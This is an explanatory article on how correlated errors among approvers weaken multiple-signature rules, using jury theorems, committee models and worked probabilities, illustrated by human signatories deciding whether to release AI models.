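# Correlated judgments and how much multiple approvals really reduce error

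## What does requiring several approvals achieve if errors are independent?

Many organisations require more than one person to approve a dangerous step. Banks ask for two signatures on a large payment, and many criminal courts convict only if the whole jury agrees. The reasoning is that one person may miss a problem, but several people will seldom all miss it. Whether this is true depends on how their mistakes are related, and the mathematics is simplest when the mistakes are independent.

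Suppose an AI company releases a model only after the head of its safety team, the chair of a board committee and an outside auditor have all approved it. Such roles are becoming common. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire external safety auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for board reviews. If each of the three signatories alone would approve one dangerous model in ten, and their errors are independent, all three would approve the same dangerous model 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in a thousand. A single signatory would let through a hundred times as many. But requiring three approvals also blocks more good models. If each signatory wrongly rejects one good model in ten, again independently, together they will block about 27% of the good ones.

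### Terms

An *approver* is a person, committee or outside body whose yes counts towards permission to release a model. Here, a model is *safe* if it meets the criteria the approvers must apply and *unsafe* if it does not. A *false approval* is permission to release an unsafe model, and a *false refusal* is refusal to release a safe one. A single approver makes the first error with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. Under a *k-of-n rule*, a model may be released if at least *k* of *n* approvers say yes, so 3-of-3 requires unanimity and 2-of-3 requires a simple majority.

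These definitions assume that there is a right answer independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of group judgment, treats this as the field's central philosophical commitment and adds that in politics the problem is often a badly defined question. Release criteria could have the same problem. If the auditor and the board mean different things by "acceptable risk", they can disagree without either being in error, and *p* and *q* have no clear meaning.

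*Independent errors* means that, given an unsafe model, one approver's mistake makes another's no more likely, and likewise for mistakes about safe models. The words "given an unsafe model" matter because good approvers often agree simply by being right about the same models. Suppose half the models are safe and two approvers each have *p* = *q* = 0.10. The second approver says yes to 82% of the models the first approves and 18% of those the first rejects. Among unsafe models alone, the second says yes to 10%, whatever the first said. Agreement that comes from both being right is harmless, so finding out whether two approvers share their mistakes requires looking at the cases where they were wrong, not at how often they agree.

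### The formula

With independent errors and the same *p* for everyone, the probability that a *k*-of-*n* rule lets an unsafe model through is

P(false approval) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

Here *j* is the number of approvers who mistakenly say yes. The factor pʲ is the probability that *j* particular people all make the mistake, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ is the probability that the remaining *n* − *j* all avoid it. We can multiply these probabilities only because the errors are independent. C(n, j) counts the ways of choosing which *j* people make the mistake. With three approvers there are three possible pairs, so C(3, 2) = 3. The sum runs from *k* to *n* because release takes at least *k* mistaken yeses.

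Under a 2-of-3 rule with *p* = 0.10, exactly two approvers err with probability 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three err with probability 0.001, so the total error probability is 2.8%. Under a unanimity rule, an error requires all *n* approvers to err, which has probability *p*ⁿ.

The probability of a false refusal is calculated the same way. Each approver says yes to a safe model with probability 1 − *q*, so replacing *p* with 1 − *q* gives the probability that the model is released, and subtracting that from one gives the probability that it is refused. Under unanimity, a single mistaken no blocks a safe model, so the probability of a false refusal is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

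The table shows the results for *p* = *q* = 0.10. These error rates are illustrative and don't come from a study of real approvers.

| Rule | False approvals (share of unsafe models) | False refusals (share of safe models) |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

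Requiring three unanimous approvals instead of one cuts false approvals from 10% to 0.1% but raises false refusals from 10% to 27.1%. With three approvers, each step from 1-of-3 to 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 lowers false approvals and raises false refusals. A larger panel can reduce both errors. The 4-of-5 rule produces half as many false approvals as 3-of-3 and less than a third as many false refusals, because a good model can still pass after one mistaken refusal. However, it requires two more competent reviewers, each of whom has to do the work.

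### Condorcet's jury theorem

This way of reasoning goes back to the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet, who published an *Essai* in 1785 on the probability that votes yield correct decisions. His best-known result is that if voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Similarly, the more times a biased coin is tossed, the more likely it is that most tosses land on the favoured side. If each voter is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority in only 35% of cases.

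For release decisions, an approver's accuracy has to be measured separately for safe and unsafe models. An approver who signs everything is right about 95% of models if 95% are safe, but has a *p* of 1. A panel of such people would never stop an unsafe model. The version of the theorem that fits here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most common in the literature, therefore requires judgments to be independent given the true state (safe or unsafe) and accuracy to be above one half in each state, which means both *p* and *q* must be below one half.

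Condorcet also considered rules stricter than a majority. According to Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, he accepted that reason alone shows that a court is less likely to condemn an innocent person if it requires a larger majority, but he wanted to calculate how large the majority should be. He set the acceptable risk of a false conviction at one in 144,768. He would have liked to base this number on the danger of crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather, a risk people take without a second thought, but he lacked the statistics. Instead, he used mortality tables and took the small difference in the chance of dying within a week between two neighbouring ages.

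If false approvals had to be as rare as that standard requires of false convictions, approvers with the error rates above would need six unanimous signatures, since five would only reduce the chance of a false approval to one in 100,000. Requiring six would also block 47% of safe models. Few companies would tolerate that for long, and approvers would come under pressure to say yes more readily, which would raise *p*.

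Condorcet knew that he had assumed a great deal. In the passage that Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, he supposes that voters have equal insight, that none of them "has any influence on the voices of the others", and that all vote in good faith. He reserved a later part of his book for what happens when these conditions fail, and wrote that this work was necessary before anyone could apply the theory in practice. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, that part covers members who sway each other's votes, members who vote in bad faith, and assemblies that require unanimity. It also covers the practice of counting relatives' votes as a single vote, which suggests that people in the eighteenth century had noticed that relatives might not judge independently.

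### Committees, hierarchies and the cost of each error

Condorcet's theorem covers only whether a decision is right or wrong, not how much harm each kind of mistake does. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) took this into account in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They began with two fallible people who screen good and bad projects. They called the arrangement a hierarchy if both people must approve a project and a polyarchy if one approval is enough. With the illustrative 10% error rates, the hierarchy approves 1% of bad projects and 81% of good ones, while the polyarchy approves 19% of bad projects and 99% of good ones.

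The two arrangements treat a project differently only when one person says yes and the other no. Choosing between them therefore comes down to whether a project with a split vote is worth accepting. Let *α* be the share of good projects, *G* the gain from accepting a good one and *L* the loss from accepting a bad one. Requiring both approvals is better when

(1 − α) · L · p(1 − p) > α · G · q(1 − q).

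The left side is proportional to the expected loss from bad projects that split the vote, and the right side to the expected gain from good ones. If *p* equals *q*, the error terms cancel. Good and bad projects then split the vote equally often, so a split vote carries no information, and the choice of rule depends only on how common bad projects are and how the loss from a bad one compares with the gain from a good one. For example, if nine candidate models in ten are safe, both signatures should be required once the loss from an unsafe release is more than nine times the gain from a safe one.

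Three years later Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to committees of any size, using the binomial formula above. They showed that a simple majority is the best rule when the two error rates are equal and a project picked blindly would on average break even. The worse the pool of projects, or the heavier the loss from a bad one, the more yeses a committee should require. In the three-approver example, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 prevents 2.7 false approvals per hundred unsafe models and adds 24.3 false refusals per hundred safe ones. With nine models in ten safe, unanimity is worth having only if an unsafe release costs more than 81 times the gain from a safe one. For a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, 81 is a low bar. For one whose worst fault is bad legal advice it may well not be met, and a majority would serve better.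 (The sum treats a refusal as final. If the developer can repair the model and submit it again, false refusals cost less and the case for strictness improves.)

Their work also explains why the 4-of-5 rule did so well. The best *k* grows more slowly than the committee size *n*; when the two error rates are equal, it rises by about one for every two new members. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee of unlimited size would make no mistakes, provided that the required share of yeses, *k*/*n*, lies between the rate at which members approve bad projects and the rate at which they approve good ones. In the example, that means between 10% and 90%. Unanimity requires 100%, so adding approvers under that rule eliminates false approvals but eventually stops all releases.

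On their account, perfection is out of reach because reviews take money and time. Passing a project up a chain reduces the number of reviews, because each reviewer after the first sees only what the previous one approved. With the error rates above, a chain of three uses an average of 1.11 reviews on an unsafe model and 2.71 on a safe one, while a committee of three always uses three. The chain is slower, though, because its reviews happen one after another.

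These results rest on strong assumptions, one of which is that all members are equally good. *Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, works out when a majority gains from two new members of different skill. Adding weaker members often helps. For example, a group whose members are each right 70% of the time improves if it adds one who is right 60% of the time and another who is right 65% of the time. But if two approvers who are each right 60% of the time join a single expert who is right 90% of the time, they can outvote the expert, and the majority is right only 79% of the time. Requiring unanimity is safer in this one respect, because adding a weak approver cannot raise the rate of false approvals. At worst, the new approver signs everything and the rate stays the same.

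A second assumption is that *p* and *q* do not change when the approval rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz defend it with a proof that committee members who want the best outcome will vote according to their own evidence, for any committee size and any required number of yes votes, provided that evidence is right more often than wrong for both good and bad projects. The proof only compares voting with one's evidence to voting against it. It does not cover an approver who barely reads the file because two others will read it too, which is the more likely failure in an office. If requiring a third signature makes each signatory careless enough to raise *p* from 0.10 to 0.22, the three will approve slightly more unsafe models than two careful signatories did.

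Their model assumes independence by using the binomial formula. The assumption suits the organisation they describe, in which each member gathers information that the others cannot fully share and reports only a yes or a no. Three approvers who all read the same test report don't fit that description, so for them the one-in-a-thousand figure is a best case.

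## How much of that benefit does correlation remove?

Correlation can remove most of the benefit, and it removes the largest share when each approver is reliable. If two approvers each pass one in ten unsafe models and err independently, requiring both approvals instead of one cuts false approvals by a factor of 10. With an error correlation of 0.3, the factor falls to 2.7. If each approver passes one in a hundred unsafe models, the same correlation lowers the factor from 100 to 3.3. These error rates and correlations are illustrative, as are any below without a named source.

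### Two approvers

Take an unsafe model and score each approver 1 for a mistaken yes and 0 for a no. Each score has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The error correlation *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between the two scores. It compares how often both approvers err with how often they would do so by chance, *p*², and divides the difference by the variance:

ρ = [P(both err) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

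Rearranging gives

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the rate at which both approvers would err by coincidence, and the second is the excess due to correlation. With *p* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the terms are 0.010 and 0.027, so both approvers pass 3.7% of unsafe models. Correlation accounts for nearly three quarters of those failures.

Dividing the formula by *p* gives the probability that the second approver errs when the first already has, which is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). In the example it is 37%, against 10% for an approver whose errors are independent. The second signature therefore divides the rate of false approvals by

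1 / (p + ρ(1 − p)).

A second approver of the same quality divides the number of false approvals by 1/(*ρ* + *p*(1 − *ρ*)). This factor never exceeds 1/*ρ*, because the denominator is never less than *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.3, the second approver cuts false approvals by at most a factor of 3.3, however small *p* is.

| Error correlation ρ | Divisor at p = 0.10 | Divisor at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
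| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the pair of approvers with the higher error rate keeps about half of the benefit that independence would give, while the more reliable pair keeps less than a tenth. This is because coincidental double failures fall with the square of the error rate *p*, while the extra double failures from correlation fall roughly in proportion to *p*. Cutting each approver's error rate from 10% to 1% makes coincidental double failures a hundred times rarer, but the extra ones only about nine times rarer.

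This comparison holds *ρ* fixed, which is a stronger assumption when errors are rarer. With a correlation of 0.3, the second approver is 3.7 times more likely than usual to err after the first has erred if *p* is 0.10, and 31 times if *p* is 0.01. Extra care might raise *ρ* by removing mostly the mistakes that only one approver makes, or lower it by removing mostly shared ones. A correlation measured on common mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the correlation between rare ones.

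The correlation *ρ* is harder to interpret when approvers have different error rates. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both err is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]. Suppose one approver passes 10% of unsafe models and the other passes 1%. They can both err on at most 1% of unsafe models, so the correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. At that value, which sounds moderate, the weaker approver also passes every unsafe model that the better one passes, so requiring the weaker one's approval as well prevents no false approvals.

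### Three or more approvers

For two equally reliable approvers, *p* and *ρ* are enough to calculate how much of the benefit correlation removes, but for three they are not. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) explains why. Three people who can each be right or wrong produce eight possible patterns of votes. The probabilities of those patterns must add up to one and match three individual error rates and three pairwise correlations, which gives seven equations for eight unknowns. To solve them, we also need to know how often all three err together. With ten approvers, there are 56 equations and 1,024 unknowns.

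With *p* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.3, each pair errs together on 3.7% of unsafe models, but all three could err together on anywhere from 0% to 3.7%. Kaniovski works out the range for three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two. All three are wrong in 0% to 10% of cases, and the majority is right in 70% to 90%, so the majority can do worse than a single juror.

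Even if the correlation between every pair of approvers is zero, all of them can fail together far more often than if they were fully independent. Suppose ten approvers review a population of unsafe models, of which 1% fool all ten, 90% fool exactly one (a different approver each time, in equal shares) and 9% fool nobody. Each approver errs on 10% of the models and each pair errs together on 1%, just as they would if they were independent. But all ten fail together on one unsafe model in a hundred, compared with one in ten billion under full independence. Mathematicians have long tried to calculate how high the probability of such a joint failure can be. Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are*, give exact formulas for events that are individually very rare or very common.

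A figure for three or more approvers therefore requires an assumption about how errors cluster. One simple assumption is a *common-cause mixture*. In a share *λ* of cases, all the approvers effectively cast one and the same vote, which is wrong with probability *p*. In the remaining cases they err independently. Then

P(all n err) = λp + (1 − λ)pⁿ.

For two approvers, this reduces to the earlier formula with *λ* in place of *ρ*, so a common-cause share of 0.3 produces a pairwise correlation of 0.3.

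The *beta-binomial model* assumes instead that unsafe models differ in how hard they are to recognise. Each has its own probability *x* of fooling any one approver, and given *x*, the approvers err independently. Across models, *x* follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean *p* and variance *ρp*(1 − *p*). The chance that all *n* approvers err is the average of *x*ⁿ, which works out as

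P(all n err) = ∏ (α + i)/(α + β + i), multiplied from i = 0 to i = n − 1,

where α = *p*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and β = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*. Each factor is the probability that the next approver errs when all the earlier ones have. For three approvers in the example, the product is 0.10 × 0.37 × 0.515, or 1.9%.

The two models give the same results for one approver and for any pair. The table shows how far they diverge for three or more approvers, with *p* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.3.

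| Rule | Independent errors | Common-cause mixture | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 10-of-10 | 0.00000001% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 7.3% |

In the mixture, the false approval rate can't fall below 3%, however many approvers are added, because every approver would pass that share of unsafe models (*λp*). Two signatures provide almost all the benefit of unanimity, and a third lowers false approvals only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

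The beta-binomial model has no such floor because each additional approver always has some chance of catching an unsafe model. About 4.5% of unsafe models fool a given approver more than half the time, but only about 0.1% do so more than nine times in ten. False approvals decline slowly because the unsafe models that get past the first few approvers are mostly the ones that are hard to catch. After nine approvers have missed the hazard, the tenth misses it 81% of the time. Going from ten approvers to twenty cuts false approvals about fourfold. If errors were independent, it would cut them by a factor of ten billion.

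The mixture roughly describes a flawed test that hides a hazard from everyone who relies on it, while the beta-binomial roughly describes a hazard that is visible but subtle. A real review could involve both, and pairwise data alone are not enough to determine the proportion of each.

Under majority rule, the order of the two statistical models reverses. The probability that at least two of three approvers err is three times the probability that a given pair both err, minus twice the probability that all three err. The pair probability is 3.7% in both models, so the majority error rate is 11.1% minus twice the probability that all three err. When all three err together more often, there are fewer cases in which exactly two err. On the beta-binomial assumption, a majority of three passes 7.3% of unsafe models, not much better than the 10% that one approver passes alone.

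Larger panels do not restore Condorcet's result that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. As more approvers are added, the majority's false approval rate falls towards 3% in the mixture and about 4.5% in the beta-binomial, because those are the shares of unsafe models that more than half of all possible approvers would approve. According to Kaniovski's summary, the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the jury theorem still holds if the average correlation stays below a limit, which becomes stricter as the jury grows.

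Average correlation alone does not determine how much of the benefit is lost. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Peleg and Zamir construct juries whose votes stay positively correlated on average at any size, but whose majority is still certain to be right in the limit. They combine a correlated group with enough always-right jurors to form a majority. Few companies could assemble such a panel, but the construction shows that the outcome depends on which jurors share errors as well as how strongly they share them.

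### The effective number of votes

A common shortcut replaces a correlated panel with a smaller independent one. It starts from the variance of the average vote. With *n* equally reliable approvers, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*, because every pair of votes adds a covariance to the individual variances. For *m* independent votes it is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

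effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.3, three votes are worth 1.9 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. No panel, however large, is worth more than 1/*ρ*, or 3.3 independent votes.

The idea comes from research on combining estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that dependent sources carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and they derived limits on the precision that dependent sources can reach. The result was unexpected enough that *Operations Research* published a note six years later, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), to explain it intuitively. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* reports that assuming zero correlation between forecasts can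 make the confidence bands around their combination much too narrow.

An effective number of votes is useful for judging how precise an average is, but using it as an exponent understates the chance that all three approvers err. Three approvers are worth 1.875 votes, and 0.10 raised to the power 1.875 is 1.3%. The mixture gives 3.1% and the beta-binomial 1.9%.

The shortcut's error is easiest to see with two approvers, because *p* and *ρ* then determine the exact chance that both err. At a correlation of 0.3, if each approver errs 10% of the time, that chance is 3.7%, but the shortcut gives 2.9%. If each errs 1% of the time, the chance is 0.31% and the shortcut gives 0.08%, which understates the risk almost fourfold.

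The shortcut fails because variance measures how widely the votes usually spread around their average, while a false approval under unanimity requires every vote to be wrong. Two panels can have the same variance but very different chances of that happening. For ten approvers, the shortcut gives a failure rate of 0.2%, which happens to match the beta-binomial. The mixture has the same effective number of votes, but its failure rate is about fifteen times as high.

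### False refusals

Correlation also reduces how often a panel blocks safe models when approval must be unanimous. If three approvers each wrongly refuse one safe model in ten, they make an average of 0.3 mistaken refusals per safe model, however correlated their judgments are. Correlation concentrates these refusals on fewer models, and because one refusal is enough to block a release, fewer safe models are blocked.

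With independent errors, the 3-of-3 rule blocks 27.1% of safe models. In the mixture with *λ* = 0.3, the figure is

λq + (1 − λ)[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] = 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.271 = 22.0%.

The beta-binomial gives 20.8%. These calculations assume that approvers' mistakes are as correlated for safe models as for unsafe ones, which may not be true. A misleadingly alarming test result could make all of them refuse a safe model even if they rarely miss the same real hazard.

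As correlation rises, unanimity behaves more like a single approver. It lets through more unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones, until both error rates reach 10% at a correlation of 1. A 2-of-3 majority makes more errors of both kinds. When each approver's false-approval and false-refusal rates are both 10%, the majority's rates each rise from 2.8% to 5.0% in the mixture or 7.3% in the beta-binomial.

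These changes can affect the choice between the two rules. With independent errors and nine models in ten safe, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 was worthwhile only if the harm from an unsafe release was more than 81 times the gain from a safe one. The two rules differ only when exactly two approvers say yes. In the mixture, the shared votes never split, so correlation makes such cases 30% less common for both safe and unsafe models, and the threshold stays at 81. In the beta-binomial, exactly two approvers say yes to 5.4% of unsafe models and 13.5% of safe ones, so the threshold falls to about 23. Correlation makes the third approval less effective than it would be with independent errors, but it can still strengthen the case for unanimity because it weakens the majority rule even more.

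In *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications*, Kaniovski (2010) concludes that correlation harms a jury's competence under rules close to a simple majority and improves it under rules close to unanimity. This seems to contradict the finding that correlation increases false approvals under unanimity. Kaniovski gives a formula for the probability that at least *k* of *n* correlated jurors vote correctly. If each is right with probability *r*, correlation raises that probability when (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) is greater than *r* and lowers it when it is smaller. When the two are equal, correlation makes no difference, and Kaniovski and his co-author Alexander Zaigraev call that value of *k* the correlation-robust quota. For eleven jurors who are each right 90% of the time, the quota is ten correct votes.

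When all approvers must sign, correlation between them reduces false refusals but makes false approvals more likely. A "correct verdict" in this work means that at least *k* jurors vote correctly, whichever answer is true, and an approval rule can require a different *k* for each decision. Under 3-of-3, releasing a safe model takes three correct votes, so *k* is 3, (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) is 1, and correlation helps. Stopping an unsafe model takes only one correct vote, so *k* is 1, the fraction is 0, and correlation always hurts. Under 2-of-3, both decisions need two correct votes, so the fraction is 0.5 and correlation hurts both unless approvers are worse than a coin toss.

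The formula also assumes that every correlation beyond the pairwise ones is zero. In the running example, it makes all three approvers err on 0.9% of unsafe models and at least two of them on 9.3%. It therefore predicts fewer wrong approvals than both earlier models if approval must be unanimous, and more if a majority is enough. It cannot describe large, strongly correlated panels. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, give the highest correlation the formula allows, which is 0.2 for eleven jurors who are each right 90% of the time. They consider the formula better suited to committees and expert groups than to electorates. They also find that, within its limits, a correlated jury can be less competent than a single member if individual competence is low and correlation is high, and that adding jurors can make the jury worse.

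### When nobody knows the correlation

A company may know roughly how often each approver errs but not how often both err together. If two approvers have the same error rate *p*, and *p* is below one half, the probability that both err can be anything from 0 to *p*, or 0% to 10% in the example. At 0%, they never wrongly approve the same unsafe model. At 10%, they wrongly approve exactly the same unsafe models, so the second signature has no effect.

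The bounds in Kaniovski limit the false approval rate of a *k*-of-*n* rule to *np*/*k*, where *p* is each approver's error rate. If three approvers are each wrong 10% of the time, the rate can't exceed 10% when approval must be unanimous, but it can reach 15% under a 2-of-3 majority. This happens if each pair errs together on a separate 5% of unsafe models while the third approver is right. Every error then coincides with exactly one other, which is enough for a majority. The risk of requiring unanimity is false refusals, which can range from 10% to 30%.

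de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, asked what a decision-maker should do in this position. Their decision-maker knows how accurate each source of information is on its own but nothing about how the sources are correlated, and wants the policy with the best guaranteed payoff, meaning the highest expected payoff under the worst possible correlation. They proved that with two states of the world and two actions, such as safe or unsafe and release or refuse, no policy guarantees more than picking the single best source and ignoring all the others.

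The result is easy to see when the approvers are identical, because in the worst case they all make the same decisions. It is less obvious when they have different strengths. Suppose a strict approver passes 5% of unsafe models and blocks 30% of safe ones, while a lenient approver passes 20% and blocks 5%. If the company requires both signatures, false approvals can be as high as 5%, if the lenient approver also passes every unsafe model the strict one passes. False refusals can reach 35%, if the two never block the same safe model. The strict approver alone has rates of 5% and 30%. If one signature is enough, the worst cases are 25% and 5%, compared with 20% and 5% for the lenient approver alone.

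The proof covers every other way of combining the reports, including random choice. A policy can be described by the share of safe models it releases and the share of unsafe ones. Each approver alone makes a certain set of these pairs achievable. A company that chooses at random which approver to follow can reach a larger region, formed by connecting all these sets with straight lines. de Oliveira and his co-authors show that under some pattern of correlation, no way of combining the reports can reach a pair outside that region. Expected payoff is linear in the two shares, so its highest value lies at a corner of the region, and a company can reach any corner by following a single approver.

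This conclusion is guaranteed only for two states and two actions. With more actions, additional sources can help, though a problem with two states and *n* actions never needs more than *n* − 1 sources in total. If a company could also choose a limited release to selected customers, for example, two approvers might be worth consulting. Additional sources can also help when there are more than two states. In an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, one source identifies the first of three states and another identifies the third, so together they reveal the true state whatever the correlation. The same applies when "unsafe" covers both biological and cyber dangers, and a biologist can recognise only the first and a security expert only the second.

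The worst-case standard is open to objection because it assumes that the decision-maker knows each approver's error rates exactly but knows nothing about how their errors overlap. Real companies seldom face that situation. They may know that two approvers ran different tests, which is some evidence against perfect correlation, while an exact error rate for rare hazards may be impossible to obtain. The standard also ignores benefits in every case but the worst. With two identical approvers and 10% error rates, the second signature might raise false refusals from 10% to 20%, but it cannot raise false approvals, and at a correlation of 0.3 it cuts them from 10% to 3.7%. A company that fears a bad release much more than a delay has good reason to require the second signature.

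Relying on a single source can also be best when policies are judged by *regret*, which does count missed benefits. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what someone who knew the true correlation would achieve. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies equally reliable agents who each recommend one of two actions. It shows that, in a sufficiently large group, picking one agent at random and following that agent's advice minimises the worst possible regret. The paper also includes a case with two agents in which a different rule is best, so its result gives no general reason for a company with two or three approvers to listen to only one.

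Levy and Razin take a middle course in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures* by considering a limited range of correlations. They set a bound *a* on how far the probability of any combination of signals may depart from its value under independence. If *a* is 5, for example, the decision-maker allows for joint errors up to five times as frequent as independence predicts. They illustrate the stakes with the 2016 US presidential election, which Hillary Clinton lost. Nate Silver of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight calculated that the site's model would have given her a 99.8% chance of winning if it had treated polling errors in different states as independent. The model treated them as correlated, and its forecast of a Clinton victory was one of the most cautious.

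Choosing the bound is hard when errors are rare. For two approvers with 10% error rates, a correlation of 0.3 makes joint errors 3.7 times as frequent as independence predicts, so a bound of 5 allows for it. At error rates of 1%, the same correlation makes them 31 times as frequent, and a bound of 5 rules it out. A fixed bound also has less effect as the panel grows. Ten independent approvers with 10% error rates would all fail once in ten billion cases, and five times that is still negligible, but under the common-cause mixture all ten would fail in 3% of cases. Levy and Razin find the same effect in the rating of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. As the number of mortgages in a bundle rises, an analyst who allows for limited correlation gives nearly the same rating as one who ignores correlation.

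## Why do approvers who never confer make the same mistakes?

Approvers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if something else influences them all. They may have read the same test report, faced the same subtle hazard or learned the same methods. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann warn against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because voters do not affect one another. A secret ballot keeps one vote from influencing another, but it does not remove any *common cause*, meaning a fact that influences two or more votes at once. The entry's examples include witness reports, shared scientific concepts and the heat of the room.

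Common causes usually make approvers' mistakes positively correlated. If one approver wrongly passes a model, it is more likely than usual that the test was flawed or the hazard was hard to see. Either problem would also mislead the next approver, so a second mistake becomes more likely even if the two never confer.

### Shared evidence

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury is almost never wrong. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) describe a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and the jurors cannot think of an innocent explanation for it. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they all rely on the same misleading evidence.

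In Condorcet's model, the truth influences each vote directly, as if every juror had investigated the crime separately. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences a body of evidence, which in turn influences the votes. Once the evidence is fixed, the defendant's guilt or innocence makes no further difference to how anyone votes, and the jurors' votes are independent of one another.

Jurors can still disagree, because they may interpret the evidence differently. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a defendant's smile, which one juror takes as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt. It measures a juror's competence by the probability of voting as an ideal observer of the same evidence would. This probability must exceed one half but can vary from case to case,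 for example from 95% when the evidence is clear to 55% when it is confusing. The ideal observer interprets the evidence perfectly but does not know the truth, and so is also fooled by misleading evidence.

Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that ten jurors have voted to acquit. Under Condorcet's assumptions, their votes don't help you predict the eleventh juror's. In Dietrich and List's model, they suggest that the evidence is badly misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too.

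"A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence" proves that as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with an ideal observer of that evidence, so its probability of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 95% of cases and each juror interprets it correctly 95% of the time. One juror is then right in 90.5% of cases and a majority of three in 94.3%, but no jury, however large, can exceed 95%. If jurors who were each right 90.5% of the time made independent errors, a majority of three would be right in 97.5% of cases.

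The limit also applies to confidence in a verdict. If half of all defendants are guilty and the evidence misleads in one case in ten, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, even a unanimous verdict from millions of jurors can't make guilt more than 90% probable, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

For release decisions, the body of evidence is often a report by an *evaluation team*, the group that runs the tests on which approvers rely. Let *m* be the probability that the report fails to show a hazard that the team's methods could have shown, and *b* the probability that an approver says yes although the report does show it. If the report shows no hazard, assume that every approver says yes. If it does show one, assume that the approvers misread it independently. Then

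P(all n approve an unsafe model) = m + (1 − m)bⁿ.

The table uses illustrative values of 5% for both *m* and *b*. The last column shows the result if errors were independent and each approver had the same overall error rate.

| Approvers who must all say yes | False approvals with one shared report | False approvals with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.09% |

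The second approver removes nearly all the risk of misreading the report, so a third adds almost nothing. Neither can catch the 5% of unsafe models whose hazard is missing from the report. With two approvers, halving *b* lowers false approvals only from 5.2% to 5.1%, while halving *m* lowers them to 2.7%. A company in this position would gain far more from improving its tests than from having approvers read more carefully.

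More careful reading also raises the correlation between approvers' errors. With the values above, the correlation is 0.49. If each approver misreads only 1% of the reports that show a hazard, it rises to 0.83, because nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the report itself. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that approvers are careless or that one is copying another.

If approvers sometimes refuse a model whose report shows no hazard, false approvals can fall below 5%, but only because some refusals happen to be right. Suppose each approver refuses 5% of such models at random. Three approvers would then pass 4.3% of unsafe models instead of 5.0%, but they would also block 14% of the safe models with clean reports.

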